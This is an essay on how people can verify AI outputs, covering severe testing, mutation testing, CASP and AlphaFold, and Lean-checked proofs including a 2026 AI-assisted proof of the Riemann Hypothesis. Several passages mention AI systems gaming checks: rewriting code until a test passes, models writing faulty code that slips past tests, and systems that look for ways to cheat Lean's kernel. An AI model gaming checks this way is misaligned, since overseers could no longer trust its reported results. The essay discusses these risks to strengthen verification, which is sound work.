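Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose complementarity as a further indicator of technical performance. Often a person uses an AI system's prediction to reach a decision, and a patient or manager then has to decide whether to accept it. Ferrario and colleagues treat the person and the system together as the process. This team shows complementarity on a set of cases if it makes fewer or smaller errors than either would alone, that is, if L(team) < min(L(person), L(AI)), where L is the measured error.

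They call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it supports the claim that a team is reliable without making it so. It isn't necessary for reliability, because no team could improve on an AI system that never made mistakes. It isn't sufficient either. If a doctor misreads 40% of scans, an AI system misreads 38% and the two together misread 35%, the team shows complementarity but is still unreliable.

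Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge the measure's other weaknesses. It has little theory behind it, and people can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide what to do about today's scan. It covers accuracy but not, for example, fairness. It also doesn't account for the size of the improvement or the time and effort it takes.

Complementarity may be too rare to help much. Ferrario and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that teams of people and AI often did better than people alone but on average no better than the stronger partner. On prediction tasks, the teams did worse on average than the stronger partner. A patient therefore shouldn't assume that a doctor's involvement has made an AI prediction more accurate. If a hospital can show that its team has done much better than either partner through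 different groups of patients, that is good evidence for preferring the team, but the patient also needs to know how often the team is wrong.

### What reliability requires of the dose program

A reliabilist would first have to decide which process produced a given dose. If it is the AI system that wrote the program, the relevant figure is how often that system writes correct programs of this kind. But the hospital has one fixed program, and the system's record on other programs is only indirect evidence about this one. If the process is the program itself, its success rate depends entirely on which patients the staff use it for, because it always gives the same dose for the same weight.

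The relevant group for a 2 kg baby is small babies, because their weight may affect both the program's calculation and how they clear the drug. The program has no record for this group.

Durán's indicators would give the hospital more evidence about whether the program is reliable. A pharmacist could check doses across the whole range of weights, including the lightest babies, and a specialist in newborn medicine could say whether the rule fits what is known about how newborns process the drug. Other hospitals could try the program and report any problems. But if the pharmacist found a wrong dose at 2 kg, the program would be unreliable for a baby of that weight, even if the specialist approved the rule and the other hospitals were satisfied.

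## The view that only a demanding test counts as verification

People who hold this view say that an output deserves trust only after it has passed severe tests, meaning tests it might well have failed. A pharmacist learns more by trying a dose program once for a 2 kg patient than by trying it for a 20 kg patient for the thousandth time, because the program might well fail at 2 kg.

### From Popper to Mayo

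The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that observations can never prove a general theory. However many white swans people see, the next one may be black. But one black swan refutes "all swans are white", so Popper advised scientists to look for the observations most likely to refute their theories. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far starlight would bend near the Sun, and astronomers who measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919 could easily have found a different figure. Popper called a theory that had survived tests like this "corroborated", by which he meant that it had done well so far, not that it was probably true.

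Popper never defined severity precisely, but the philosopher Deborah Mayo has spent much of her career doing so. Her *Severe Testing* (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been unlikely to pass the test so well if it were false. The dose program's record of 1,000 patients treated without incident meets the first condition for the claim that the program is right for everyone, but not the second, because a program that was wrong for patients under 3 kg would have produced the same record.

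Like reliabilists, Mayo requires a method to perform well over many uses, but she doesn't think this is enough. She thinks a method's record supports a particular claim only if it shows that the method can detect the ways that claim could be wrong.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to AI by treating "this algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict" as a hypothesis. For example, an algorithm meant to predict which patients will become sicker might really be predicting which ones will cost the most. The paper proposes a test designed so that an algorithm that predicts something other than its intended target will probably fail.

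### The arithmetic of a passed check

How much a pass is worth depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of outputs that are correct before anyone checks them
- s, the probability that a correct output passes
- f, the probability that a wrong output passes, or the false-pass rate

The probability that an output is correct, given that it passed, is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, 600 of them correct, and the check passes 95% of the correct ones, or 570. If the check also passes 30% of the 400 wrong programs, another 120 get through, and about 83% of the programs that pass (570 of 690) are correct. If it passes only 2% of the wrong ones, 8 get through, and about 99% of the programs that pass are correct.

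Improving s has a much smaller effect. If the first check passed every correct program instead of 95% of them, the figure would rise only from 82.6% to 83.3%.

### Why the false-pass rate is usually unknown

People notice false rejections because someone whose correct work fails will usually complain. When a wrong output passes, nobody has a reason to look at it again. To measure f, the share of wrong outputs that pass, testers need a set of outputs they already know to be wrong, identified by a better method than the check itself.

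Testers can't tell from the overall pass rate how many of the passed programs are correct. In the example with f = 30%, 69% of the programs pass, and 83% of those are correct. But 69% would also pass if about 73% of all the programs were correct and the check caught every wrong one, in which case all the passed programs would be correct.

Smith and Winkler (1999) describe a medical example of this difficulty in *Casey's Problem*. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive on an experimental screening test for a missing enzyme. Hers was the test's first positive result, so nobody knew how often healthy babies tested positive. Smith and Winkler had to estimate that rate and how common the condition was before they could say how worried to be.

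Even a measured false-pass rate can go out of date. It depends on which mistakes the outputs contain, and a new AI system may make different ones. A check that catches 98% of a student's errors may catch a much smaller share of a language model's.

### Unseen cases

The simplest way to lower f is to test an output on cases that were not used to produce it. Developers of predictive models usually train a model on some of their data and hold back the rest to test it. A model that has merely memorised its training data will do badly on the test.

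Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes what can happen when researchers don't keep training and test data apart. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University with the promise of chemotherapy matched to their tumours. The trials relied on a prediction model that Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had developed. A student had warned that they were keeping only the samples that fitted the model best and had removed over half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer center, separated the training and test data, the model predicted no better than chance. Potti and Nevins replied that Baggerly and Coombes hadn't used the method Potti and Nevins had used. Mayo points out that this method had little or no ability to show that the model was unreliable.

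Unseen cases also lose their value if developers use them repeatedly. Suppose an AI system can't solve a problem and keeps rewriting its program until one version passes. If each wrong version has an independent 2% chance of passing, the check is severe for one attempt but not for the whole procedure, because the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

### CASP and AlphaFold

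Researchers can rule out much of this by making their predictions before anyone has published the answers. The best-known example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and contestants try to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on proteins with published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this can bias even careful researchers' predictions towards the known results.

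*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* sets out the procedure:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have determined, or soon will, but have not made public.
2. The organisers release only the sequences.
3. The contestants submit their predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures, using standard measures and without knowing who made which prediction.

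The test is severe because a chain of amino acids could fold in so many ways that a poor method has almost no chance of finding the right shape by luck. The contestants also can't adjust their methods to fit the answer, because they haven't seen it.

One of the main measures, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. For example, percentages of 80, 90, 95 and 99 give a score of 91.

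AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, greatly improved protein structure prediction in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 improved it even more in 2020. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the median score for single proteins in 2020 was above 90, and AlphaFold2's structures were often about as accurate as experimental ones. The median is based on the best prediction for each protein, which nobody could have identified without knowing the correct structure. But in 2024 the best single method scored only slightly lower than these best predictions.

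Scores for single proteins have hardly risen since. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions are already as close to the experimental structures as errors in the experiments allow. The answers used to score a severe test can also be wrong. In 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures.

The later contests also showed where the success stopped:

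- Predictions for protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly in 2022. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the 2024 targets were still very hard, particularly antibodies bound to their targets. Each group got only about a quarter of these hard targets right.
- For RNA, a different kind of molecule, deep learning did no better than older methods in 2024. Both did very poorly when no similar structure was known.
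- AlphaFold3, released in 2024, was a modest improvement. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better than AlphaFold2 on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold2 generate a very large number of candidate structures.

The organisers chose the categories for 2026 with these failures in mind. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) lists antibody complexes and RNA among them, and 269 groups registered. Mao and Yang (2026), in the Xinhua news article *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The team runs several prediction programs and selects the best of the resulting structures. Mao and Yang give the team's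 rankings but not its scores, and the best entry in a hard category can still be wrong most of the time.

CASP directly tests only the predictions that contestants submit. A biologist who uses AlphaFold on another protein has the method's record but no experimental structure to compare with the new prediction. CASP also requires contestants to estimate how accurate their predictions are, and assessors check those estimates. For proteins, the estimates have been consistently reliable, so the biologist has some evidence about which parts of the predicted structure to trust.

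### Planted faults

Most programs have no equivalent of CASP's experimental structures, because nobody publishes the right result for every input. But programmers can find out how good their tests are by breaking the program on purpose, which is called mutation testing. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, they make small changes to the code and run the tests on each altered version (a "mutant"). The percentage of mutants that fail the tests is the mutation score.

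Suppose a programmer makes 40 mutants of the dose program, and the pharmacist's twenty test weights, between 3 kg and 100 kg, catch 32 of them. The mutation score is 80%, and the other 20% is an estimate of f. The mutants that pass also show gaps in the tests. If one of them doubles the dose for every weight below 3 kg, the pharmacist needs to test some lower weights.

Programmers more often report coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a finding that coverage is a weak indicator of how well tests detect faults once the number of tests is taken into account. Mutation scores are a better indicator, and other work cited there found that tests that catch mutants tend to catch real faults.

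The estimate of f depends on the quality of the mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) stresses that mutants must resemble real bugs to be informative. Some mutants are not faults, because they never change the output. If the program gives 2 mg per kilogram and switches to the 100 mg maximum above 50 kg, a mutant that switches at 50 kg and above gives the same doses. No general procedure can identify every such mutant, though there are usually few.

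A more serious problem is that a language model may mistake a program's bugs for intended behaviour if it reads the program before writing the tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examined tests written by 11 models. Mutation scores were informative when the program could reasonably be assumed correct and the tests were meant to catch bugs introduced later. Somebody checking a new AI-written program can't assume it is correct. According to the same study, researchers seldom measure directly how many real bugs AI-written tests detect.

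### Adversarial search

Testers can also search for the cases in which an output is most likely to fail. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and Wang (2026) gave a language model a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and told it to write a faulty solution that would still pass. They then ran a larger set of tests to confirm that the solution was faulty, which meant the original tests had wrongly passed it. The model needed less computation to find these faults when it could see the tests. In *Test vs Mutant*, one model writes tests while another introduces faults that might get past them, so each has to improve in response to the other.

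Testers can search for failures without knowing the right answers by stating a rule that every output should obey and checking it on thousands of generated inputs. For instance, a heavier patient should never get a smaller dose than a lighter one. If the program gives 8 mg at 2.9 kg and 6 mg at 3 kg, at least one dose must be wrong.

### Errors that nobody thought of

Critics object that severity depends on which errors the testers have in mind. Newton's theory of gravity passed two centuries of tests. Einstein's theory predicts nearly the same results for most of them, and the instruments of the time could not have detected the difference. So if Einstein is right, Newton's theory passed those tests despite being false. By Mayo's definition, they were not severe tests of it, though nobody could have known this before Einstein.

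Mayo responds by making smaller claims. She doesn't think a whole theory has passed a severe test just because some of its statistical predictions have, and she wants researchers to report what they have tested poorly as well as what they have tested well. On this approach, the old tests supported Newton's predictions for the speeds and distances astronomers had measured, but not his theory as an account of gravity everywhere.

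I think this is a good answer for someone deciding where to use an output, because the smaller claim is often all they need. But it doesn't help anyone discover an error they haven't imagined. Comparing outputs with independent answers helps more. CASP's assessors don't have to guess how a prediction might go wrong, because a wrong shape will differ from the experimental one whatever the cause. They can only find errors in the proteins they test, though.

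### Prior probability

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and update them on evidence, object that a severe test is not enough because p matters too. With s fixed at 95%, the formula gives these chances that a passed output is correct:

| Share correct before the check (p) | f = 30% | f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 26% | 84% |

If an AI system attempts problems so hard that only 10% of its answers are correct, about one in six of the answers that pass the stricter check will still be wrong.

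Mayo replies that being well tested and being probable are different things. Long before 2012, physicists thought the Higgs particle very probably existed, but they had not tested the claim well until that year. In the blog post *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), she discusses a student whose test results suggest he is ready for college. Suppose every ready student gets such results, 5% of unready students do too, and one in 1,000 students in his town is ready. Bayes' theorem then gives him a 2% chance of being ready. Mayo finds it odd to treat the town's figures as part of the evidence about this student, whose results are just as good wherever he lives.

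In *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, Mayo and Morey (2017) argue more generally that such calculations are irrelevant to judging a statistical test. Spanos (2010) argues that error probabilities describe procedures for drawing conclusions, not events such as picking a student from a town.

These replies work better for scientific hypotheses than for AI outputs, because a theory of gravity isn't drawn at random from a pool with a known share of true ones. But a company that receives 1,000 programs a day from the same AI system is drawing from something like a pool, and it needs to know how many of the programs it accepts will be wrong. Mayo allows the calculation when the question is about a random draw and there is a suitable probability model. The company should use p if it can estimate it. If it can't, it can still try to lower f, since p matters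 less as f falls. With f at 0.01%, 99.9% of the answers that pass are correct, even for the system that is right 10% of the time.

The two sides also disagree about whether how somebody obtained a result affects its value as evidence. Many Bayesians say that once the data are in, all that matters is how probable the competing hypotheses make them. Mayo objects that this ignores how hard somebody searched for a favorable result. She would count the 49 failures against the program that passed on its fiftieth attempt, because the procedure was likely to pass something eventually. A Bayesian can count them too, as evidence that the system rarely solves this kind of problem and that p is low. Either way, the user needs to know about the failures, so the developer has to record them.

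### A severe test of the dose program

On this view, the 1,000 unchecked doses hardly tested the dose program. The pharmacist's twenty weights are a good test for patients who weigh 3 kg or more, but f is 100% for a fault that affects only lighter patients.

Choosing weights at random would not help much. If the pharmacist picked twenty at random between 0.5 kg and 100 kg, there would be about a 60% chance that none was below 3 kg. Weights where the program is likely to go wrong would be better, such as 0.5 kg, 2.9 kg, 3 kg and the point at which the maximum dose takes effect. The pharmacist should work out the right doses from the table before seeing the program's answers, so that a plausible wrong answer doesn't influence the calculation. A programmer could then plant faults in copies of the program and see how many these weights reveal.

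If the program passes, the hospital has good evidence that it follows the table, including for the smallest babies. To validate the table itself, doctors would have to compare its doses with measurements of how babies that small clear the drug.

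## The view that a machine-checked proof settles correctness

Some people say that an output is correct once a computer has checked a proof of it step by step. Even well-chosen tests can miss the case in which a wrong output fails, but a proof can cover every case at once. Once the proof has been checked, they say, it makes no difference whether an expert, a student or an AI system wrote it.

### A proof in five lines

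People write machine-checked proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs and often helps complete them. According to the Hindustan Times, Microsoft developed one such program, Lean, in the early 2010s to verify software. Mathematicians later adopted it.

Testers can check thousands of pairs of weights to see whether a heavier patient ever gets a smaller dose. The Lean code below proves that this never happens for any pair in a program that gives 2 mg per kilogram up to a maximum of 100 mg. The code uses whole grams for weights and micrograms for doses, so the maximum is 100,000.

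```
def dose (w : Nat) : Nat := min (2 * w) 100000

theorem heavier_gets_no_less (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) :
    dose a ≤ dose b := by
  unfold dose
  omega
```

- The first line is the program. `Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The program takes a weight `w` and returns 2 × `w` or 100,000, whichever is smaller, so a baby of 2,000 g gets 4,000 micrograms, or 4 mg.
- The second line names the theorem and sets out what it assumes. `a` and `b` are any two weights, and `h` is the assumption that `a` is no greater than `b`.
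- The third line is the conclusion, that the dose for `a` is no greater than the dose for `b`. The proof starts after `by`.
- `unfold dose` replaces the word "dose" with its definition, which leaves a statement about ordinary arithmetic.
- `omega` is a tactic, meaning a program that searches for a proof. This one handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers.

If the program doubled the dose for patients under 3 kg, a 2,900 g patient would get 11.6 mg and a 3,000 g patient only 6 mg. The theorem would then be false, and `omega` would stop with an error. But a program that gave everybody 100 mg would satisfy the theorem, so this rule is only a small part of what a hospital needs to specify.

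### The kernel and the axioms

When `omega` succeeds, it produces a much longer proof in Lean's basic language, and the kernel checks that proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number", and a proof as an object of that type. For example, "12 is divisible by 4" means that 12 = 4 × k for some whole number k. A proof of this has two parts, the number 3 and a proof that 12 = 4 × 3. The kernel uses fixed rules to check that each object has the type claimed for it.

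Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including tactics and code from language models, as "untrusted search". A buggy tactic or nonsense from a language model cannot make a false theorem pass unless the kernel also has a fault. The proof therefore serves as a certificate, and users need to trust only the kernel. In the formula for a passed check, the false-pass rate is so low that it hardly matters how often the AI system is right.

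The kernel also needs a starting point. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and most mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an object from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` allows a proof to treat equivalent objects as equal, as when people treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.

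Few mathematicians would object to Lean's standard axioms. But anyone can add another axiom to their own code, including the theorem they want to prove, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof of it. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians turned to proof assistants partly because some proofs had become too long for other people to check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, made up of some 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were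 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published a version in 2005.

Hales was not satisfied with 99%, so he started a project to put the whole proof into a form a computer could check. He and his colleagues used two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and finished in 2014. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* mentions a similar delay for the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians proved it with a computer's help in 1976, but nobody formally verified the proof until 2005.

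An author may also be unsure of a proof that other experts would probably accept. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, finished a proof so convoluted that he thought he might have missed something. A year after writing it down, he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether Lean could check it. By July 2021, volunteers had verified the critical part in Lean.

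In all three cases, people translated an argument that somebody had already written for human readers. AI systems can now write Lean proofs before any readable version exists.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

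The zeros matter because they control how the prime numbers are spread out. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Thousands of published results assume it is true.

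Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. The archive has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The five headline results are the Riemann Hypothesis and four extensions of it to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The note lists steps dated from 6 October to 16 November, and Alpöge acknowledges that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

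He also wrote that an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he apologised on 23 November and said he had been joking. He did admit that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

Mathematicians see claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis every year, and nearly all of them are wrong. Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, had also made its stock-market debut the day before, which gave people a reason to suspect the timing. These would be good reasons for doubt if the claim depended on Alpöge's or Anthropic's word. But people could check the proof without trusting either, because the kernel applies the same rules to everyone's proofs.

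### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard has promoted Lean for years because, as he explains in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, he published "...and the proof is checked in Lean" on his blog, the Xena Project. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the four questions it poses for any Lean proof from an AI system:

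1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Volunteers applied all four to Alpöge's code within about a day. They published the results on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the organisations behind both endorsed the publication.

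The formal statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that, leaving aside 1 and the negative even integers, every complex number at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no proper value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one. Alpöge and Claude used this statement unchanged, so they could not have made the problem easier by rewording it.

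Dozens of people reported that they had compiled the library without errors. They also got the same export, a file that lists every definition and proof step in full.

Buzzard's next question is about a subtler failure: somewhere in the 175,187 modules, the code could replace the real zeta function with a function that is never zero. The final theorem would still be called "Riemann Hypothesis", but it would be trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. They then used two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, to compare that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library, and the statements matched.

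To rule out a kernel bug, volunteers ran the export through Lean's official kernel and several others that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Checking the export also guarded against malicious code. Lean code can run programs while it compiles and so could interfere with the result, but an export is only data.

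The communities concluded they had "full confidence" in the proof. Torres notes that when Buzzard wrote his post, people had not yet run the tests for the last two questions on many of the results OpenAI released in October. "Checked in Lean" may therefore mean only that somebody compiled the code.

### Sutherland's log

The most detailed public record of the checks is by a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He found that the five headline theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. All 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition there. The export takes up about 62 gigabytes. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, the main kernel checks stood as follows:

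| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each module in turn | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | Each module in turn | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
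| Lean's official kernel | The full export | No result yet | Still running on one thread |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, though a newer version of con-leche did. Neither problem is evidence against the proof, because no checker found a wrong step.

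The declaration of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier reports that Sutherland's run of it on the export still had no result on the morning of 22 November. Someone else's run may have finished earlier. Either way, the official kernel had already accepted every module separately, and other kernels had accepted the whole export.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and the proof was by an Anthropic employee and an Anthropic model. This would be worrying if his log were the only evidence, but he also published the files and their digital fingerprints. Anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that they have the same data, then run con-leche in a few minutes on a large enough machine.

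### Reports that the proof was unconfirmed

Some news reports said that nobody had independently confirmed the proof. For example, International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* called the hypothesis unverified on 20 November, when the checks were still under way. The next day's declaration superseded these reports, confirming that the formal statement is right and that its proof is valid.

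The declaration certifies only the Riemann Hypothesis, not the four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions. The best evidence for those four is Sutherland's log and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explained why each of the five formal statements has its intended meaning. He also compiled the library himself and checked it with Lean's kernel and nanoda, with no errors. News reports often say that Alpöge proved the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", but some mathematicians use that name for a much broader claim about other families of functions, which these theorems don't cover.

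Later checks have also gone well. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions produced with Claude, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, an ordinary 12-core computer can build it in one to two hours, so many more people can repeat the check. At the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* found some complaints about terminology and technical details, but no documented error that would refute the proof.

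International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the lack of a prize does not indicate a fault in the proof.

### What people still have to trust

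Understanding AI, a newsletter, says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is nearly right, but it leaves out the definitions. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, every checker could work perfectly and the theorem would still not be the Riemann Hypothesis. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent on the day of the release. He added, in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, that people have to make sure a Lean proof proves what they want it to prove.

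Experts have read the definitions, and there is also some indirect evidence that they are correct. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an earlier Lean proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where γ is about 0.577. For n = 10,000, the divisors add up to 24,211 and the limit is about 39,546. A definition that had accidentally made the Riemann Hypothesis trivial could hardly have led to this result. People can also check the statement of Robin's inequality more easily, because it involves only divisors and logarithms.

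*Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents the need to check definitions as a strength of the method. As AI systems' arguments become too hard for experts to review, formalisation reduces the human job to confirming that the formal statement is the intended theorem. That job was unusually small for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement is short and famous, and Mathlib contained it before Claude wrote the proof. Someone using AI to prove a new result may have to rely on definitions that the same system wrote. Even a correct Lean proof may not match the written argument released with it, as happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

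Readers also have to trust any axioms that a proof adds. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's result to more functions. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly the three extra axioms the company had declared. The company took them from published theorems, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean versions match the originals. If one of them is subtly too strong, the extension may be false even though every checker accepts it.

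Lean itself has had bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found one that made Lean show a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's library with version 4.33.1, so successful compilation alone would have been weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

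An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The risk is greater when an AI system tries thousands of variations until Lean accepts one, since some systems do look for ways to cheat. But a trick that exploits a bug in one kernel will probably fail in another that someone else wrote in a different language. Suppose each of four kernels has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let a particular false proof through. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all four accept it is 0.01^4, or one in 100 million.

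The real chance is higher because the kernels are not fully independent. They all implement the same logic, so if that logic contained a contradiction, faithful kernels would share the problem. The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron address this danger. Several checkers also read the same export, so a fault in the program that creates it could affect all of them. A faulty export is also an unlikely explanation, because Lean's kernel and lean4lean had separately checked the compiled modules.

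Hardware can also fail, for example when a memory chip changes a 0 to a 1, and a single computer could in principle accept a bad proof as a result. But dozens of people got the same export on their own machines, and a random fault wouldn't produce the same result on all of them. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the remaining doubt about the checkers and the hardware is therefore well below the 1% that Hales's referees were left with.

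### Verified software

The same method works for programs, because a program in Lean is a mathematical object that people can prove theorems about. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June describe how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, from C into Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests. The AI system then proved that compressing any data with this version, at any level, and decompressing the result returns the original data, provided the data fits within the size limit the user sets.

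A proof can establish that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original, which no amount of testing could show for every possible file. But a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files. Users still depend on tests or further theorems for those properties.

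Most existing software is not written in Lean, so programmers have to translate it before they can prove anything about it there. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used automated tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, and AI systems to write the proofs. They point out that mistakes by the AI can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean's kernel checks every proof. But if the translation tools misrepresent the Rust code, the proof is about a different program from the one people run.

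Software also depends on parts that no proof covers. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that 105 million fuzzing runs on a program written in Lean found no memory vulnerabilities but did find a bug in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run. The runs also found that certain inputs could disable the program through an unverified part that reads archive files.

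Many AI outputs cannot be proved correct. Whether a mole is benign or a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand is right depends on facts about the world, not only on definitions. A developer might prove that a forecasting program carries out its calculations correctly, but the forecast could still be wrong.

### A proof for the dose program

The dose program suits this method well. A programmer would write the hospital's dosing table as a function in Lean and then prove that the program gives the same dose as the table for every weight. If the program has a faulty branch for patients under 3 kg, the proof can't succeed, even if nobody suspected an error there.

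For a program this simple, a proof is more than the hospital needs. A computer can quickly compare the program with the table at all 99,501 whole-gram weights from 500 g to 100 kg, which would be as conclusive as a proof for that range. A proof becomes more useful as the number of inputs grows. If the dose also depended on the patient's age in days and on a blood test with 1,000 possible results, there would be more than three trillion combinations.

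The hospital would still have to make sure that the table is right and that people use the program as its author expected. A nurse who typed "2", meaning 2 kg, into a program that takes weights in grams would get a dose of 4 micrograms instead of 4 milligrams, and the theorem would still be true.

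## The view that people must understand and scrutinise the output

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed the machine checks while he still could not explain large parts of it. Some people think such a result is unfinished, or even that nobody should trust it yet. They may want somebody to understand the output itself or the system that produced it, or they may want competent people to have spent time looking for faults in the output. These demands often appear together, but they rest on different arguments, and an output can meet one and fail the others.

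### Following the output

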